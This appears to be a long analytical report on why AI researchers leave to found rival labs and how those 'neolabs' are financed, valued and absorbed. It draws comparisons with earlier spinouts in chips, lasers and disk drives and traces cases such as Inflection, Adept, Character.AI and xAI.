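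Whether researchers leave to found a rival depends on their influence inside the firm as well as the size of the disagreement. Suppose an engineer thinks the best setting is 60, everyone else thinks it is 50, and the engineer's opinion counts for 20%. The firm chooses the weighted average, 52. The gap between that and the engineer's choice is 8, and its square is 64. If founding a rival is worthwhile only when the squared gap exceeds 80, the engineer stays. Then a new chief executive arrives and the engineer's weight drops to 5%. The firm moves to 50.5, the squared gap rises to about 90, and the engineer leaves, although nobody has changed their mind.

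Several of the AI departures followed upheaval at the lab. The Amodeis left within two years of Altman becoming OpenAI's chief executive and Microsoft investing. Llion Jones left Google four months after it merged Google Brain with DeepMind, and LeCun left Meta after a reorganisation reduced his influence. But large AI labs have reorganised so often that a departure on almost any date would follow some upheaval, so the timing isn't strong evidence that upheaval caused these departures.

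Disagreement is hard to explain in theory, because rational people who share what they know and trust each other's judgement should end up agreeing. Klepper and Thompson explain it by assuming that one manager has better information and the others fail to recognise it. Their model therefore predicts that spinouts will do well, a result they admit is "virtually built into the model". It would be equally natural to assume that everyone's guesses are honest but imperfect, in which case spinouts should do less well. If a hundred researchers guess how good an idea is, the one who quits to pursue it will usually be the one whose guess was highest, and that guess is probably too high.

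Klepper and Thompson had compared the main rival explanations in *Spinoff Entry in High-tech Industries* (2005). In one, employees make a discovery and hide it from their employer to profit from it themselves. In another, the employer knows about the idea but rejects it because it would reduce existing sales. In a third, employees learn the business and copy it. Klepper and Thompson thought none of these fitted most of the evidence, because the leading founders had usually told their employers about their ideas and left in frustration after a refusal.

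Departures from AI labs have more than one explanation. Google knew all about Shazeer's chatbot, but a chatbot threatened its advertising income. Mistral's founders used what they had learned at DeepMind and Meta about training small models well, and there is no sign of a quarrel. Thompson and Chen, in *Disagreements, Employee spinoffs and the Choice of Technology*, add that some founders leave to continue old work that the parent is abandoning. This describes LeCun better than the usual story of an innovator held back by a cautious employer, since he took with him research that Meta had supported for years.

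### What happened in chips, lasers and disk drives

Fairchild Semiconductor is the most famous parent company, with 24 spinouts by Klepper and Thompson's count. Eight people founded it in 1957 after leaving the laboratory of William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, over his management and choice of technology. Two groups left Fairchild in 1961 to make integrated circuits, which put many components on one chip, because Fairchild's head of research, Gordon Moore, had not seen their full potential. In 1968, Moore left with Robert Noyce to found Intel, partly because Fairchild was failing to turn new technology into products.

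By 1975, Fairchild and four of its descendants were among the ten largest American chipmakers. Klepper (2009), in *The Origin and Growth of Industry Clusters*, found that three of those four had spun out of Fairchild directly and the fourth had come from one of its spinouts. His data covered 623 companies that began making integrated circuits between 1965 and 1987.

Klepper and Thompson also list the reasons behind thirteen leading Silicon Valley chip spinouts from 1957 to 1986. Five involved disagreement over technology or strategy and eight involved conflict with management, with Fairchild counted in both. The remaining one involved personal tensions. Poor stock options contributed to two of the management conflicts. Anthropic's founding had a similar mix of causes, in which a dispute over who should be in charge is hard to separate from a dispute over what the company should do.

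The American laser industry provides a broader sample. In *Entry by Spinoffs*, Klepper and Sleeper (2005) gathered data on every company that entered it up to 1994. Of the 465 whose origins they could trace, 69, or about 15%, were spinouts. According to Klepper and Thompson, these survived much longer than other new companies, and about as long as the most durable group of established firms that moved into lasers. Klepper and Sleeper also studied eight spinouts in detail, one for each main type of laser. In five, the founders left to develop a technology that they had worked on but the parent company had decided not to pursue. Three spinouts licensed technology from their parents.

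For example, Spectra-Physics, which made lasers for scanners, considered a miniature version but decided against it. A research manager who believed in the smaller laser left in 1981 and helped found Uniphase, whose work led to hand-held scanners.

The disk drive industry has the most detailed statistics. In *Knowledge Transfer Through Inheritance*, Agarwal, Echambadi and colleagues (2004) followed it from 1977 to 1997 through a trade report covering every producer. Of 153 entrants, 40 were spinouts, and they survived at a higher rate than any other kind of entrant. They were also first to sell four of the five new drive sizes of the period, although an established firm had developed the technology. Conner Peripherals, for instance, was founded by former employees of two larger manufacturers that had developed a 3.5-inch drive and then chosen not to sell it.

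Agarwal and colleagues scored each disk drive firm on its technology (how densely its drives stored data compared with the best available) and on how often it was among the first to sell a new drive size. Firms that were strong on either measure produced more spinouts. They expected firms that were strong on both to produce fewer, because engineers there would see their inventions reach customers and have less reason to leave. Google before ChatGPT fits this idea well, because it had leading technology but few products that openly used it.

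OpenAI does not fit this pattern, since it led in both research and products and still lost the founders of several rivals. The disk drive numbers make that less surprising than the paper's summary suggests. By the paper's fitted equation, a firm with top scores on both measures would still produce spinouts at nearly 80% of the rate of a firm that led only in technology. That estimate is imprecise because it rests on few spinouts. Bringing inventions to market quickly may keep some researchers, but there is little reason to expect it to keep most of them.

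Established firms were not always slow. Klepper and Thompson cite research on disk drives which found that more experienced firms were more likely to enter new markets. The case histories also mostly cover the leading spinouts and rely partly on what founders said, so they are open to the same doubts as the AI founders' accounts. After a company succeeds, its founder's old disagreement looks like foresight. According to the Computer History Museum, many of Fairchild's offspring failed because of weak products, bad timing or poor management, and fewer people have asked why their founders left.

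Corporate research leads some employees to found startups even when they have no quarrel with their employer. Babina and Howell (2024), in *Entrepreneurial Spillovers from Corporate R&D*, found that when American companies increase their research spending, more employees leave to join the founding teams of startups. According to Columbia Business School, doubling research spending leads to 8.4% more such departures. Most of these startups are outside the employer's industry, apparently because the employer would have to enter an unfamiliar business to use the idea. Periodic Labs fits this pattern, since its founders applied their knowledge of AI to materials science. But the effect is too modest to explain by itself the dozens of AI labs founded in 2025 and 2026.

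### Cost and danger

Fairchild's founders needed about $1.5 million, and Klepper and Thompson describe AMD, a 1969 spinout from Fairchild, as having started with minimal capital. A new AI lab may spend more than $1.5 million on computing in a day once it trains large models. Under the disagreement theory, higher founding costs should mean fewer spinouts, started only by people who disagree very strongly. But the number of AI spinouts rose while the cost of competing at the frontier was rising steeply.

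This is probably because investors now bear most of the cost. In the invented example, suppose they pay the whole $1 billion and the founder keeps 20% of the company. Even a founder who agrees with management that the project has only a 5% chance of success has an expected gain of 0.2 × 0.05 × $10 billion, or $100 million. Only the investors need to believe the chance is much higher. When money is this easy to raise, researchers can leave without real disagreement, so the theory applies better to Anthropic in 2021 than to many of the neolabs.

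The law can also make leaving harder. Klepper and Thompson cite a study of biotechnology which found that selling a company or listing it on the stock market led to more startups nearby, but only in states that restricted non-compete clauses. These clauses bar employees from joining or founding a rival. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, enforces almost none of them.

Disagreement about danger departs further from the theory. Suppose the researcher and management both give the project a 30% chance of success, so both expect a gain of $2 billion. The researcher also sees a 1% chance that the system will do $1 trillion of damage to the rest of the world. That adds an expected cost of $10 billion, so by the researcher's estimate the project is $8 billion worse than doing nothing. This researcher has a reason to stop the project and perhaps to resign, but no obvious reason to build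 the same system elsewhere.

Founding a rival makes sense only to people who hold further beliefs, for example that somebody will build the system anyway and that a more careful lab can improve the outcome. Anthropic has also long argued that much safety research requires access to the most capable models. People who share the worry but not these beliefs have tended to do something else. Paul Christiano, who had led language model alignment at OpenAI, left at about the same time as the Amodeis to concentrate on safety theory. In April 2021 he founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit in Berkeley. Anthropic's first funding round, announced a month later, was more than 450 times as large as the $265,000 grant the centre received in 2022 from the foundation Open Philanthropy. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI three years after Christiano, also chose a nonprofit.

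The two routes partly overlap. Beth Barnes left OpenAI to join Christiano and started a team to test whether models could do dangerous things. Before GPT-4's release in 2023, the team tested whether it could copy itself and acquire resources on its own, and concluded that the version it tested could not. The team later became METR, an independent nonprofit. It could test GPT-4 early only because OpenAI gave it access. Anthropic's founders avoided that dependence by training models themselves.

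Customers eventually showed that Conner was right about the smaller disk drive. They can't settle an argument about safety that way, because a careless lab may make the better product, and a careful one may go bankrupt before anyone learns whether its precautions were necessary. Anthropic's revenue is good evidence that people want to use Claude, but it is very little help in judging whether the founders were right to distrust OpenAI with the technology.

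## How were the new labs paid for?

In June 2023, weeks after starting Mistral, its founders raised €105 million, an enormous sum for a first round at the time. By the end of 2026, AMI Labs, Ineffable Intelligence and Discovery Loop had each raised about ten times as much in their first rounds, though none had a product. Most of this money came from venture capital firms, which invest other people's money in young companies in exchange for shares. In the article that Low republished, the investor Pete Sonsini called a venture-backed lab "a new thing." Before the AI boom, venture capital firms mostly paid startups to find uses for research that somebody else had funded.

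Large early rounds became common in other kinds of startup too. The data company Crunchbase calculated that, in the first weeks of 2026, over 40% of the money in seed and Series A rounds (usually a startup's first two) went into rounds of $100 million or more (Fortune, 2026).

### What investors are buying

According to Future Nexus, Thinking Machines reportedly did not tell prospective investors what it was working on, and its pitch included neither a product nor a financial plan. Investors could only have been investing in Mira Murati and the people she had hired. Such people are scarce, and Leonis Capital, in a report carried by 新浪科技, guesses that only a few thousand people in the world could credibly lead a training run near the frontier.

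A high valuation helps a lab hire researchers. If investors value a lab at $5 billion, it can offer a researcher 0.5% of the company, worth $25 million on paper. A lab valued at $500 million would have to give up 5% to match that. Radical Ventures notes that some researchers see well-funded new labs as the less risky choice, because the money will last longer. So a big round attracts researchers, and their arrival helps justify a higher valuation in the next round.

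Valuations can therefore rise sharply without new evidence about the research. Biotechnology companies also spend years without revenue, but each stage of their clinical trials gives investors a result that outsiders can check. AI labs have no equivalent, and most share their internal tests selectively, if at all. In late 2025 Thinking Machines sought a valuation of $50 billion, about four times its last one. Leonis attributes the difference mostly to investors' mood. The round never closed, so the $12 billion valuation of July 2025 remained the last one investors had paid.

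Investors hope that if the research fails, a larger company will want the staff. Radical Ventures, in its survey of neolabs, treats this as the most likely outcome, ahead of both reaching the frontier and collapse. Large technology companies had already hired the leaders of Character.AI, Inflection and Adept. Specialist labs can be valuable too. *The Neolab Wild West* (Joshi, Faulkner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the German software company SAP committed more than €1 billion to buying Prior Labs, which makes models for tables of data.

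A team's resale value protects investors much better if they bought in at a low price. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has about 50 employees, so its $32 billion valuation comes to $640 million per employee. Meta offered a few individuals hundreds of millions of dollars, but nobody would pay that much for every member of a staff, so most of SSI's valuation must reflect what its research might become. Radical also warns that few potential buyers remain and that some of these deals pay investors little.

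The remaining attraction is the small chance of owning part of the next Anthropic. Suppose a fund buys shares in a lab at a $5 billion valuation, later rounds halve its percentage stake, and the lab ends up worth $1.5 trillion. The fund gets back 150 times its money, so it breaks even if one in 150 such investments succeeds and the others return nothing. At an entry price of $32 billion, it would need about one success in 23. Breaking even would not compensate the fund for years of waiting, but it can still reasonably back a lab that it expects to fail if the price is low enough.

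### What the founders give up

A company usually raises money by issuing new shares, which reduces the percentage that existing shareholders own, an effect called dilution. SSI raised $1 billion at a $5 billion valuation and then $2 billion at $32 billion. If both valuations are post-money, meaning that they include the new money, the first investors bought 20% of the company and the second group bought 6.25%. The second round then reduced every existing stake by 6.25% of its size, so the original holders' 80% became 75%.

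| SSI's shareholders | After the $1 billion round | After the $2 billion round | Paper value after the second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders, staff and any other original holders | 80% | 75% | $24 billion |
| First-round investors | 20% | 18.75% | $6 billion |
| Second-round investors | None | 6.25% | $2 billion |

SSI's founders and staff gave up a quarter of the company for $3 billion, and within about seven months the first investors' shares were worth six times what they had paid, on paper. Nvidia's investment in July 2026 diluted everyone again, but Dina reported that neither company disclosed the terms. If Nvidia invested the planned $5 billion at a pre-investment valuation of $32 billion, it bought 5/37 of SSI, or 13.5%, and the founders and staff now have about 65%.

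Founders have been selling smaller stakes even as the rounds have grown. Mistral's first investors got 44% of the company if its €240 million valuation included their investment, or 30% if it didn't. In January 2026, Humans& raised about four times as much as Mistral had in that first round and sold no more than 11%.

A headline valuation also overstates what investors think a company is worth today. Venture investors usually hold preferred shares, so if the company is sold, they get their money back before founders and staff get anything. On standard terms, a sale of SSI for $3 billion would have repaid its first two rounds in full and left founders and staff with nothing. An investor can therefore accept a $32 billion valuation without believing SSI would sell for that much. SSI has not published its terms, so the protection may be stronger or weaker than usual.

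Founders can keep control of a company even as new investment shrinks their ownership stake. At Thinking Machines, the founders' shares carry 100 times the usual votes, so they could own 1% of the company and still have a narrow majority, with 100 votes for every 99 held by the other shareholders. Murati also has one more vote on the board than all the other directors combined. If there were four other directors and they all opposed her, she would win by five votes to four.

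Investors accept such terms because they are competing for a place in the round and are mostly betting on the founder anyway. They also keep some influence beyond their votes, because a lab that spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year soon has to raise more money, and investors who have lost confidence can refuse to provide it.

### Money that arrives in stages

Some announced sums include money that the company may never receive. Investors often divide a deal into tranches, portions that they pay at different times or only if the company meets agreed targets. In April 2026, The New Claw Times (2026) reported that Google would invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, with $10 billion paid at the start and up to $30 billion dependent on performance milestones. By the time Anthropic went public in November, Google had invested about $23 billion in it in total, so at least $17 billion of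 the announced $40 billion had not been paid.

Tranches can also have different prices, which can make the announced valuation misleading. If a venture firm pays $100 million for shares at a post-money valuation of $1 billion, and soon afterwards another $100 million at $3 billion, the company can announce that it has raised $200 million at $3 billion. But the firm now owns about 13% of the company, so it invested at an average valuation of about $1.5 billion. Outsiders rarely see these details. Gimlet Labs, a startup that makes AI models run more efficiently, announced that it had raised $300 million at a valuation of about $3 billion, 16 times its previous one. The Information's *Gimlet's Three-Tranche Deal Reveals AI Funding Frenzy* later revealed that the deal had three tranches.

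Staged payments let investors limit their losses if a lab makes no progress, and a lab that expects to grow may prefer to sell some of its shares later at a higher price. But a lab needs to reserve chips years in advance, and it can't safely do that with money that depends on a research result.

### Investors who sell the chips

Nvidia has invested in more neolabs than any venture firm has. Leonis lists Nvidia as a shareholder in 34 of the 119 companies it tracks. Most of these labs spend much of their money buying Nvidia's chips or renting them from cloud companies, so part of Nvidia's investment comes back as sales.

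Whether this is a bargain for Nvidia depends on how scarce chips are. If Nvidia invests $1 billion in a lab that spends it all on Nvidia's chips, the chips cost Nvidia about $250 million to supply, because its gross margin is roughly 75%. If those chips would otherwise have gone unsold, Nvidia has obtained $1 billion of shares for about $250 million. But if another customer would have paid cash for them, Nvidia has given up that sale, and the shares have cost it the full $1 billion.

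Chips were scarce for most of 2026, so Nvidia could probably have sold the same chips without investing in the labs that bought them. Its investments do help keep promising labs from switching to a competitor's chips. The arrangement would be more worrying in a slump, when Nvidia could keep its sales up by funding its own customers, and its revenue would then be a poor measure of outside demand for AI.

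The loop often includes a neocloud, a cloud company that specialises in renting out AI chips. Nvidia owns stakes in some of the largest neoclouds, which are also its customers (Robbins, 2026, *Neoclouds Secure Record Funds as Nvidia’s Huang Says More Investment Is Required*). Nvidia can therefore own shares in both a lab and the neocloud the lab pays, while supplying the chips that both depend on. If the lab fails, Nvidia may lose its investment in the lab, a source of demand for its chips, and some of the value of its neocloud shares.

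Cloud companies make similar deals. Part of what Google promised Anthropic in April was computing capacity, which costs Google less to provide than Anthropic would pay for it elsewhere. Anthropic has since promised to spend far more with Google and Amazon than they have invested in it, and it has large revenue from customers with no stake in the arrangement. A neolab without revenue can pay its suppliers only with investors' money, so the case for calling its purchases circular is much stronger.

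Related parties other than suppliers also invested. Fortune noted that Tesla put $2 billion into the $20 billion round of xAI, another of Elon Musk's companies. Because Musk was on both sides of the deal, Tesla's shareholders had to trust that he had agreed to a fair price.

### Parent labs as investors

Alphabet invested in Discovery Loop after Jeff Dean and three colleagues left Google to start it. The $1.2 billion round also included more than 200 individual investors, BNN Bloomberg reported. Dean initially sought about $1 billion at a valuation of roughly $10 billion, according to Sina Tech (新浪科技). If that valuation held, the investors together got about a tenth of the company.

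Alphabet may have liked Dean's idea but preferred not to fund all of it. A minority stake also gives it a share of the profit if Google's own approach turns out worse, and keeps Google on good terms with four people who know its systems very well and might need a cloud provider or want to come back. The theory of disagreement in the previous section would not predict this investment, because an employer that turned down a project expecting to lose money should not want to buy shares in it at an outsider's price.

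Alphabet's venture arm, GV, makes the same kind of investment in people who never worked for Google. Stanciuc reported that it joined the October round of Flapping Airplanes, a company trying to reduce the need for data and chips, which Google has in abundance.

OpenAI has been less accommodating than Google. It is not known to have invested in Anthropic, SSI or Thinking Machines, and in October 2024 it asked investors in its own $6.6 billion round not to back five rivals, including Anthropic, SSI and xAI. Google's approach is probably better for founders who leave, though a spinout funded by its former employer may find it harder to keep its research plans secret from that employer.

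### How much money, and how much compute

Radical Ventures lists more than 40 neolabs, which had raised $40 billion over three years. Leonis lists 119, which had raised $94.3 billion since 2024. Leonis uses a broader definition and includes many robotics, drug-discovery and Chinese companies, which probably explains most of the difference. Both firms invest in AI startups and benefit if the field looks important, and no independent organisation seems to have published a count.

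More neutral totals exist for AI as a whole. S&P Global (2026) puts funding for AI companies in 2025 at over $200 billion, half of all technology funding, while the research firm PitchBook, which Low cites, gives $222 billion for American startups alone. Neolabs account for a fairly small part of AI funding, whichever total for them is right. Radical Ventures estimates that the frontier labs have raised nearly $400 billion and neolabs pursuing general intelligence $15 billion.

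Anthropic's public offering raised $81.3 billion before the banks bought extra shares, according to Dominguez and Tottman (2026), *Anthropic’s $81.3B IPO, Nvidia rejects Huang’s return, OpenAI launches GPT-6.2*. That is twice Radical's total for all the neolabs. The extra shares raised this to $93.5 billion, almost exactly Leonis's total.

A billion dollars may be enough to pay for a single training run of a frontier model. If a lab rents Nvidia's H100 chips for $3 an hour each, though prices vary widely between contracts, and runs them at 40% of their peak speed, each chip performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour. At that rate, $1 billion buys nearly 5 × 10^26 operations, which is about seven times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-5 and about the same as its estimate for Grok 4.

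A lab also has to pay for researchers and experiments, so it can't spend its money that way. If it spends 60% of the money on compute and puts a tenth of that into the final run, as OpenAI did in 2024, the run gets about 3 × 10^25 operations, less than half of GPT-5's estimated total and roughly one-seventeenth of Grok 4's. Newer chips might double or triple the amount, which would bring the lab to about the level of GPT-5, a model from August 2025.

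Thinking Machines provides a rough check on the estimate above. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, so Inkling's 41 billion active parameters and 45 trillion tokens imply about 1.1 × 10^25 operations. The company had raised $2 billion, but its first model used even less computation than the estimate would allow. It was also paying for Tinker and saving money for later models.

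With its first billion dollars, a new lab can test an idea and train a respectable model, but it can't keep up with the frontier labs by using their methods. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent a billion dollars on compute and infrastructure about every nine days. A new lab must either find a method that uses far less compute or raise much larger sums later.

### Is it a bubble?

*Billion-Dollar AI Unicorns With No Revenue or Products* (2026), an opinion column from 24/7 Wall St., argues that the bubble should be obvious because neolabs have little to protect them from competitors, several may be chasing the same market, and nobody knows whether the research will work or whether customers will want the result. The revenue figures support this. Only 16 of the 119 companies in Leonis's data have disclosed any revenue, and the disclosed figures bear little relation to valuation. Mistral,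 with annual revenue of about $400 million, and the robotics company Skild, with $30 million, both had valuations of $14 billion.

The growth in funding can't last either. By Radical's figures, neolabs raised about $37 billion of their $40 billion in a single year, and the amount they raised was doubling every six months. At that rate, two years later they would be raising around $400 billion every six months, as much as all the frontier labs have raised so far.

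Investors reply that people said similar things about OpenAI and Anthropic. Radical calls these companies "existence proofs" that a new team can reach the frontier, and says that although most neolabs won't succeed, "the one that does may justify the entire portfolio". One more Anthropic would be worth many times what investors have put into all 119 companies. But Anthropic's success is better evidence that a frontier lab can be valuable than that a new one can still catch up, because Anthropic started when reaching the frontier cost much less, and it now has more than $100 billion to defend its position.

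Even a lab that succeeds may disappoint its investors, just as railways changed the economy but ruined many of the people who financed them. Leonis compares two labs that both end up worth $100 billion. One is valued at $32 billion today, like SSI, and needs $15 billion more before it can sell anything, so today's investors would make about 2.5 times their money. The other is valued at $1 billion and needs $300 million more, so its investors would make about 87 times theirs. These results assume that the later money comes in at twice today's valuation. At today's valuation, greater dilution would cut the returns to about 2.1 and 77 times.

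Leonis expects funding to continue but to come from different kinds of investors. It estimates that 60% of the capital is in labs whose ideas are expensive to test and slow to sell, and only 8% is in labs that suit an ordinary venture fund. A government that wants its own AI, or a chipmaker that wants customers, can accept a lower return on its shares in a lab. Joshi and colleagues at the venture firm NEA expect investors to wait five to seven years for a commercial signal. They conclude that specialised labs, the kind NEA has mostly backed, are a better investment than general ones.

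The prices of many neolabs look like a bubble, because they have risen much faster than any public evidence about the research. But a crash in neolab shares alone would probably do limited damage. In June 2026 Joshi and colleagues put the combined private valuation of AI research labs at $1.68 trillion, with 93.6% of it in general-purpose frontier labs, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and SSI. The other labs account for about $108 billion. Most neolabs also raised money by selling shares, so if they fail, investors lose money but there is little debt to repay.

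The companies that rent them chips, known as neoclouds, are in a more fragile position. CoreWeave, one of the best-known, borrowed heavily to build its data centres, and rising interest rates were hurting such companies by October 2026, according to *Investors Turn on Data Center Builders* (Weber, Sriram and Renbarger, 2026). Neoclouds have to keep paying interest even if their customers fail. If a neocloud failed, even a neolab with plenty of money could lose the chips it was counting on.

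## Which spinouts lost their founders or their independence?

Some of the earlier spinouts gave up on reaching the frontier well before the neolab boom. Between March and August 2024, Microsoft, Amazon and Google hired the founders of Inflection, Adept and Character.AI, which had together raised about $2 billion. Each used a licence-and-hire deal, in which a large company pays to license a startup's technology and hires its leaders without buying the startup. xAI also lost its founding team and its independence, but its chief founder controlled the company that acquired it.

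### How a licence-and-hire deal works

Microsoft's deal with Inflection, announced on 19 March 2024, is the best documented case because Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated it. Its decision, *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), describes the deal's components but redacts the amounts. Maginative's *Microsoft Reportedly Paying Inflection $650 Million for AI Talent and Tech* reports most of those amounts.

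1. Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's staff and hired almost the whole team of about 70, including the co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan.
2. Microsoft paid about $620 million for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology, so Inflection could still use it and license it to others.
3. Microsoft paid about $30 million more for a waiver, in which Inflection and its shareholders gave up any claims over the hiring.
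4. Microsoft relaxed the terms of a credit line of about $140 million, which helped the remaining company keep going.
5. Microsoft agreed to assign some of the people it had hired to give Inflection technical help for a while.

The startup then passes much of the money to its investors. *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal* (Hu and Varghese) reports that Inflection used the licence fee to pay Greylock, Dragoneer and some others 1.5 times what they had invested. Maginative reports that investors in the later $1.3 billion round were due 1.1 times their money. That would come to $1.43 billion, more than twice what Microsoft paid, so Inflection must have also used unspent cash or left some investors out. Microsoft was one of the investors. A source told Fast Company Middle East that the deal probably cost Microsoft over $1 billion, including pay. Suleyman's Microsoft stock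 vests over ten years, which gives him a strong reason to stay.

Employees who don't get an offer keep their jobs at a company that has lost most of the people who built its models. The company still has its technology and perhaps some cash, but its new managers have to find a business that costs less to run.

Large companies have a few reasons to hire a startup's staff and license its technology rather than merge with it. Microsoft told the CMA that it had no use for a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark. The CMA found that Microsoft's internal documents supported this "to an extent" but also pointed to other motives, which it blacked out. Companies can also move faster this way. In the United States, they had to report most acquisitions worth more than about $120 million in 2024 and usually wait 30 days before completing them. Job offers and a non-exclusive licence don't normally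 trigger those requirements.

The large company could also hire the people without paying the startup. Albergotti (2024), in *Investors in Adept AI will be paid back*, suggests that it pays because researchers who may want to found another company need to avoid leaving their investors with a loss.

### Inflection after Microsoft

Suleyman, Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in 2022 to make a "personal AI" for everyone. Inflection's last model before the deal came fairly close to OpenAI's in the company's own tests, but its chatbot, Pi, never attracted many users.

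The CMA opened its inquiry in July 2024 and ruled in September that the deal was a merger. It reasoned that AI models quickly become obsolete, so the team that develops them is the core of the business. Hiring that team can therefore amount to acquiring the business, even without other assets. The CMA then cleared the deal because Pi put little pressure on its competitors. Potential business customers had found nothing in Inflection's models that made them more attractive than established products.

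The ruling makes sense for Inflection alone. But a regulator that looks at each struggling startup separately will probably clear all of these deals, even if a few large companies end up employing most of the people who might have challenged them.

Inflection turned to business customers under a new chief executive, Sean White. In late 2024 White said the company would no longer compete to build the next generation of models. Little has been published about Inflection since, and there is no sign that it has resumed that work.

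### Adept and Amazon

Adept, which was building agents to operate ordinary software, had talked to Microsoft first. Fortune (2024) reported in mid-June that the two companies had signed preliminary terms. Microsoft replied that it had "zero intent" to purchase any of Adept, but this did not rule out a deal to license its technology and hire its staff.

On 28 June Adept announced a deal with Amazon instead. Amazon hired chief executive David Luan, four other co-founders and about two-thirds of the staff, and took a non-exclusive licence. According to Albergotti, Adept kept around $25 million, and investors roughly recovered the $414 million they had put in but made no profit. Adept's last valuation had been $1 billion.

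Within weeks of Amazon's deal with Adept, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) informally asked Amazon for details, according to Reuters' *FTC seeking details on Amazon deal with AI startup Adept, source says* (2024). A group of senators urged a full investigation in a letter published by Senator Wyden's office. No enforcement action is known to have followed.

GeekWire reported in 2026 that Luan was leaving Amazon less than two years after he arrived, and that only one of the five co-founders remained there. Two of the others had gone to Meta and one to the software company Databricks. The team did produce an agent product, Nova Act, for Amazon. Adept apparently still exists. Dynamic Business' *Adept AI*, a directory entry and so a weak source, describes a smaller company under Zach Brock that sells workflow software and no longer trains frontier models.

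### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Google's deal with Character.AI in August 2024 was far larger, at $2.7 billion. Google rehired Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas along with about 30 of the company's roughly 130 employees, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*. Investors received $88 a share, about two and a half times the price at the last funding round. Character.AI kept its app and most of its staff, and switched to open models such as Meta's Llama.

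The US Justice Department later examined whether Google had structured the deal to avoid a merger review, as Fortune (2025) reported, but it is not known to have brought a case. The families who sued Character.AI over harm to their children also sued Google, and both companies agreed to settle in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, reports that advertising revenue had grown fivefold in 13 months, but compute still accounted for 45% of costs. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company told the court its legal costs had contributed to the bankruptcy, but that the business was unsustainable even without them. Koebler calls the bankruptcy one of the first dominoes of an AI bubble,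 but that seems too broad a conclusion to draw from an entertainment app with a young audience, many lawsuits and little revenue per user.

Character.AI's chief executive had left for Disney a month before the company filed for bankruptcy. Disney then bid $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's technology and for certain legal claims, and Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the app, brand and models with a bid of over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Together the bids come to about 2% of what Google paid in 2024. According to The News International (2026), the larger bid includes $24.7 million in cash for a platform with 21 million accounts, or little more than a dollar per account. State regulators have objected, and the court was due to consider the sales on 7 and 8 December.

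Google had Shazeer's help for less than two years before he left again, which may still have been worth the money.

### xAI without its co-founders

Elon Musk started xAI in 2023 with eleven co-founders. Igor Babuschkin and several others had worked at DeepMind, Christian Szegedy came from Google, Kyle Kosic from OpenAI and Greg Yang from Microsoft. By the end of March 2026, all eleven had left xAI.

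The departures were slow at first, then very fast. Dated headlines in DoNews' *xAI*, a Chinese news feed, show that five had left by about 10 February, seven by the end of that month, and the remaining four during March. Yang stepped back because of Lyme disease. Others left as Musk reorganised the company and brought in people from Tesla and SpaceX, his rocket company, which suggests that they had lost influence, though few have publicly explained why they left.

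SpaceX merged with xAI in early February, at a combined valuation of $1.25 trillion. Musk said the purpose was to build solar-powered data centres in space. More immediately, the merger let xAI draw on the money SpaceX was preparing to raise from the stock market. Musk announced in May that xAI would no longer be a separate company, and it took the name SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*).

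Musk conceded in March that Grok, xAI's family of models, had to be rebuilt from the foundations, according to PCWPlus' *Névleg is összeolvadt a SpaceX és az xAi*. In May he said that a new model with 1.5 trillion parameters had finished training, and that supplementary training had added a lot of data from the coding company Cursor. By July, Grok 4.5 was only four points behind the leader on coding work. So xAI was still competitive a few months after losing every co-founder but Musk, though the people who left had built much of what it was still using.

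SpaceX also rents computing power to its rivals. IBTimes UK's *Another AI Firm Is Paying SpaceX $6.3B for Nvidia Compute* (2026) reports that Reflection AI agreed to pay $150 million a month for it, after Google and Anthropic had committed $26 billion. A lab that expected to need all its chips for its own models would probably not rent so many to competitors. In November the AI group, by then called SpaceX Super Intelligence, laid off about 60 people, most of the team behind its image and video generator, according to The Information's *Elon Musk's AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*.

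### Eleven outcomes

The table covers the best-known companies founded from 2016 to 2024 whose main business was developing general-purpose AI and that had at least one leading founder from OpenAI, Google, DeepMind or Meta. It leaves out OpenAI, the parent lab of several of them. "Absorbed" means that the model-building team became part of a larger company, even if the startup still exists in name.

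| Company | Founded | Position in early December 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | Publicly listed, among the leaders | Independent at the frontier |
| Cohere | 2019 | Sells to businesses and governments, merging with Aleph Alpha | Independent, not at the frontier |
| Mistral | 2023 | Sells open models and computing capacity | Independent, not at the frontier |
| Sakana AI | 2023 | About to train its first language models from scratch | Independent, not at the frontier |
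| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | No released model | Independent, not at the frontier |
| Reflection AI | 2024 | Released its flagship open model in October 2026 | Independent, not at the frontier |
| Inflection | 2022 | Team to Microsoft, 2024 | Absorbed |
| Adept | 2022 | Team to Amazon, 2024 | Absorbed |
| Essential AI | 2023 | Team to Nvidia, 2026 | Absorbed |
| xAI | 2023 | Merged into SpaceX, 2026 | Absorbed, still near the frontier |
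| Character.AI | 2021 | Founders to Google, 2024; bankrupt, 2026 | Closed as a company, app up for sale |

Of the eleven spinouts, one is independent and at the frontier, five are independent but not at the frontier, four have been absorbed and one went bankrupt. If Inflection and Adept count as independent because the companies still exist, seven are independent but not at the frontier and two have been absorbed.

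The list probably makes spinouts look more durable than they are, because small companies that fail attract little attention. It also excludes specialists such as Covariant, a robotics company whose founders came from OpenAI. *Amazon Boosted by Covariant* describes how Amazon hired three of those founders and about a quarter of the company's staff in August 2024, in another licence-and-hire deal.

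### The cost of the next model

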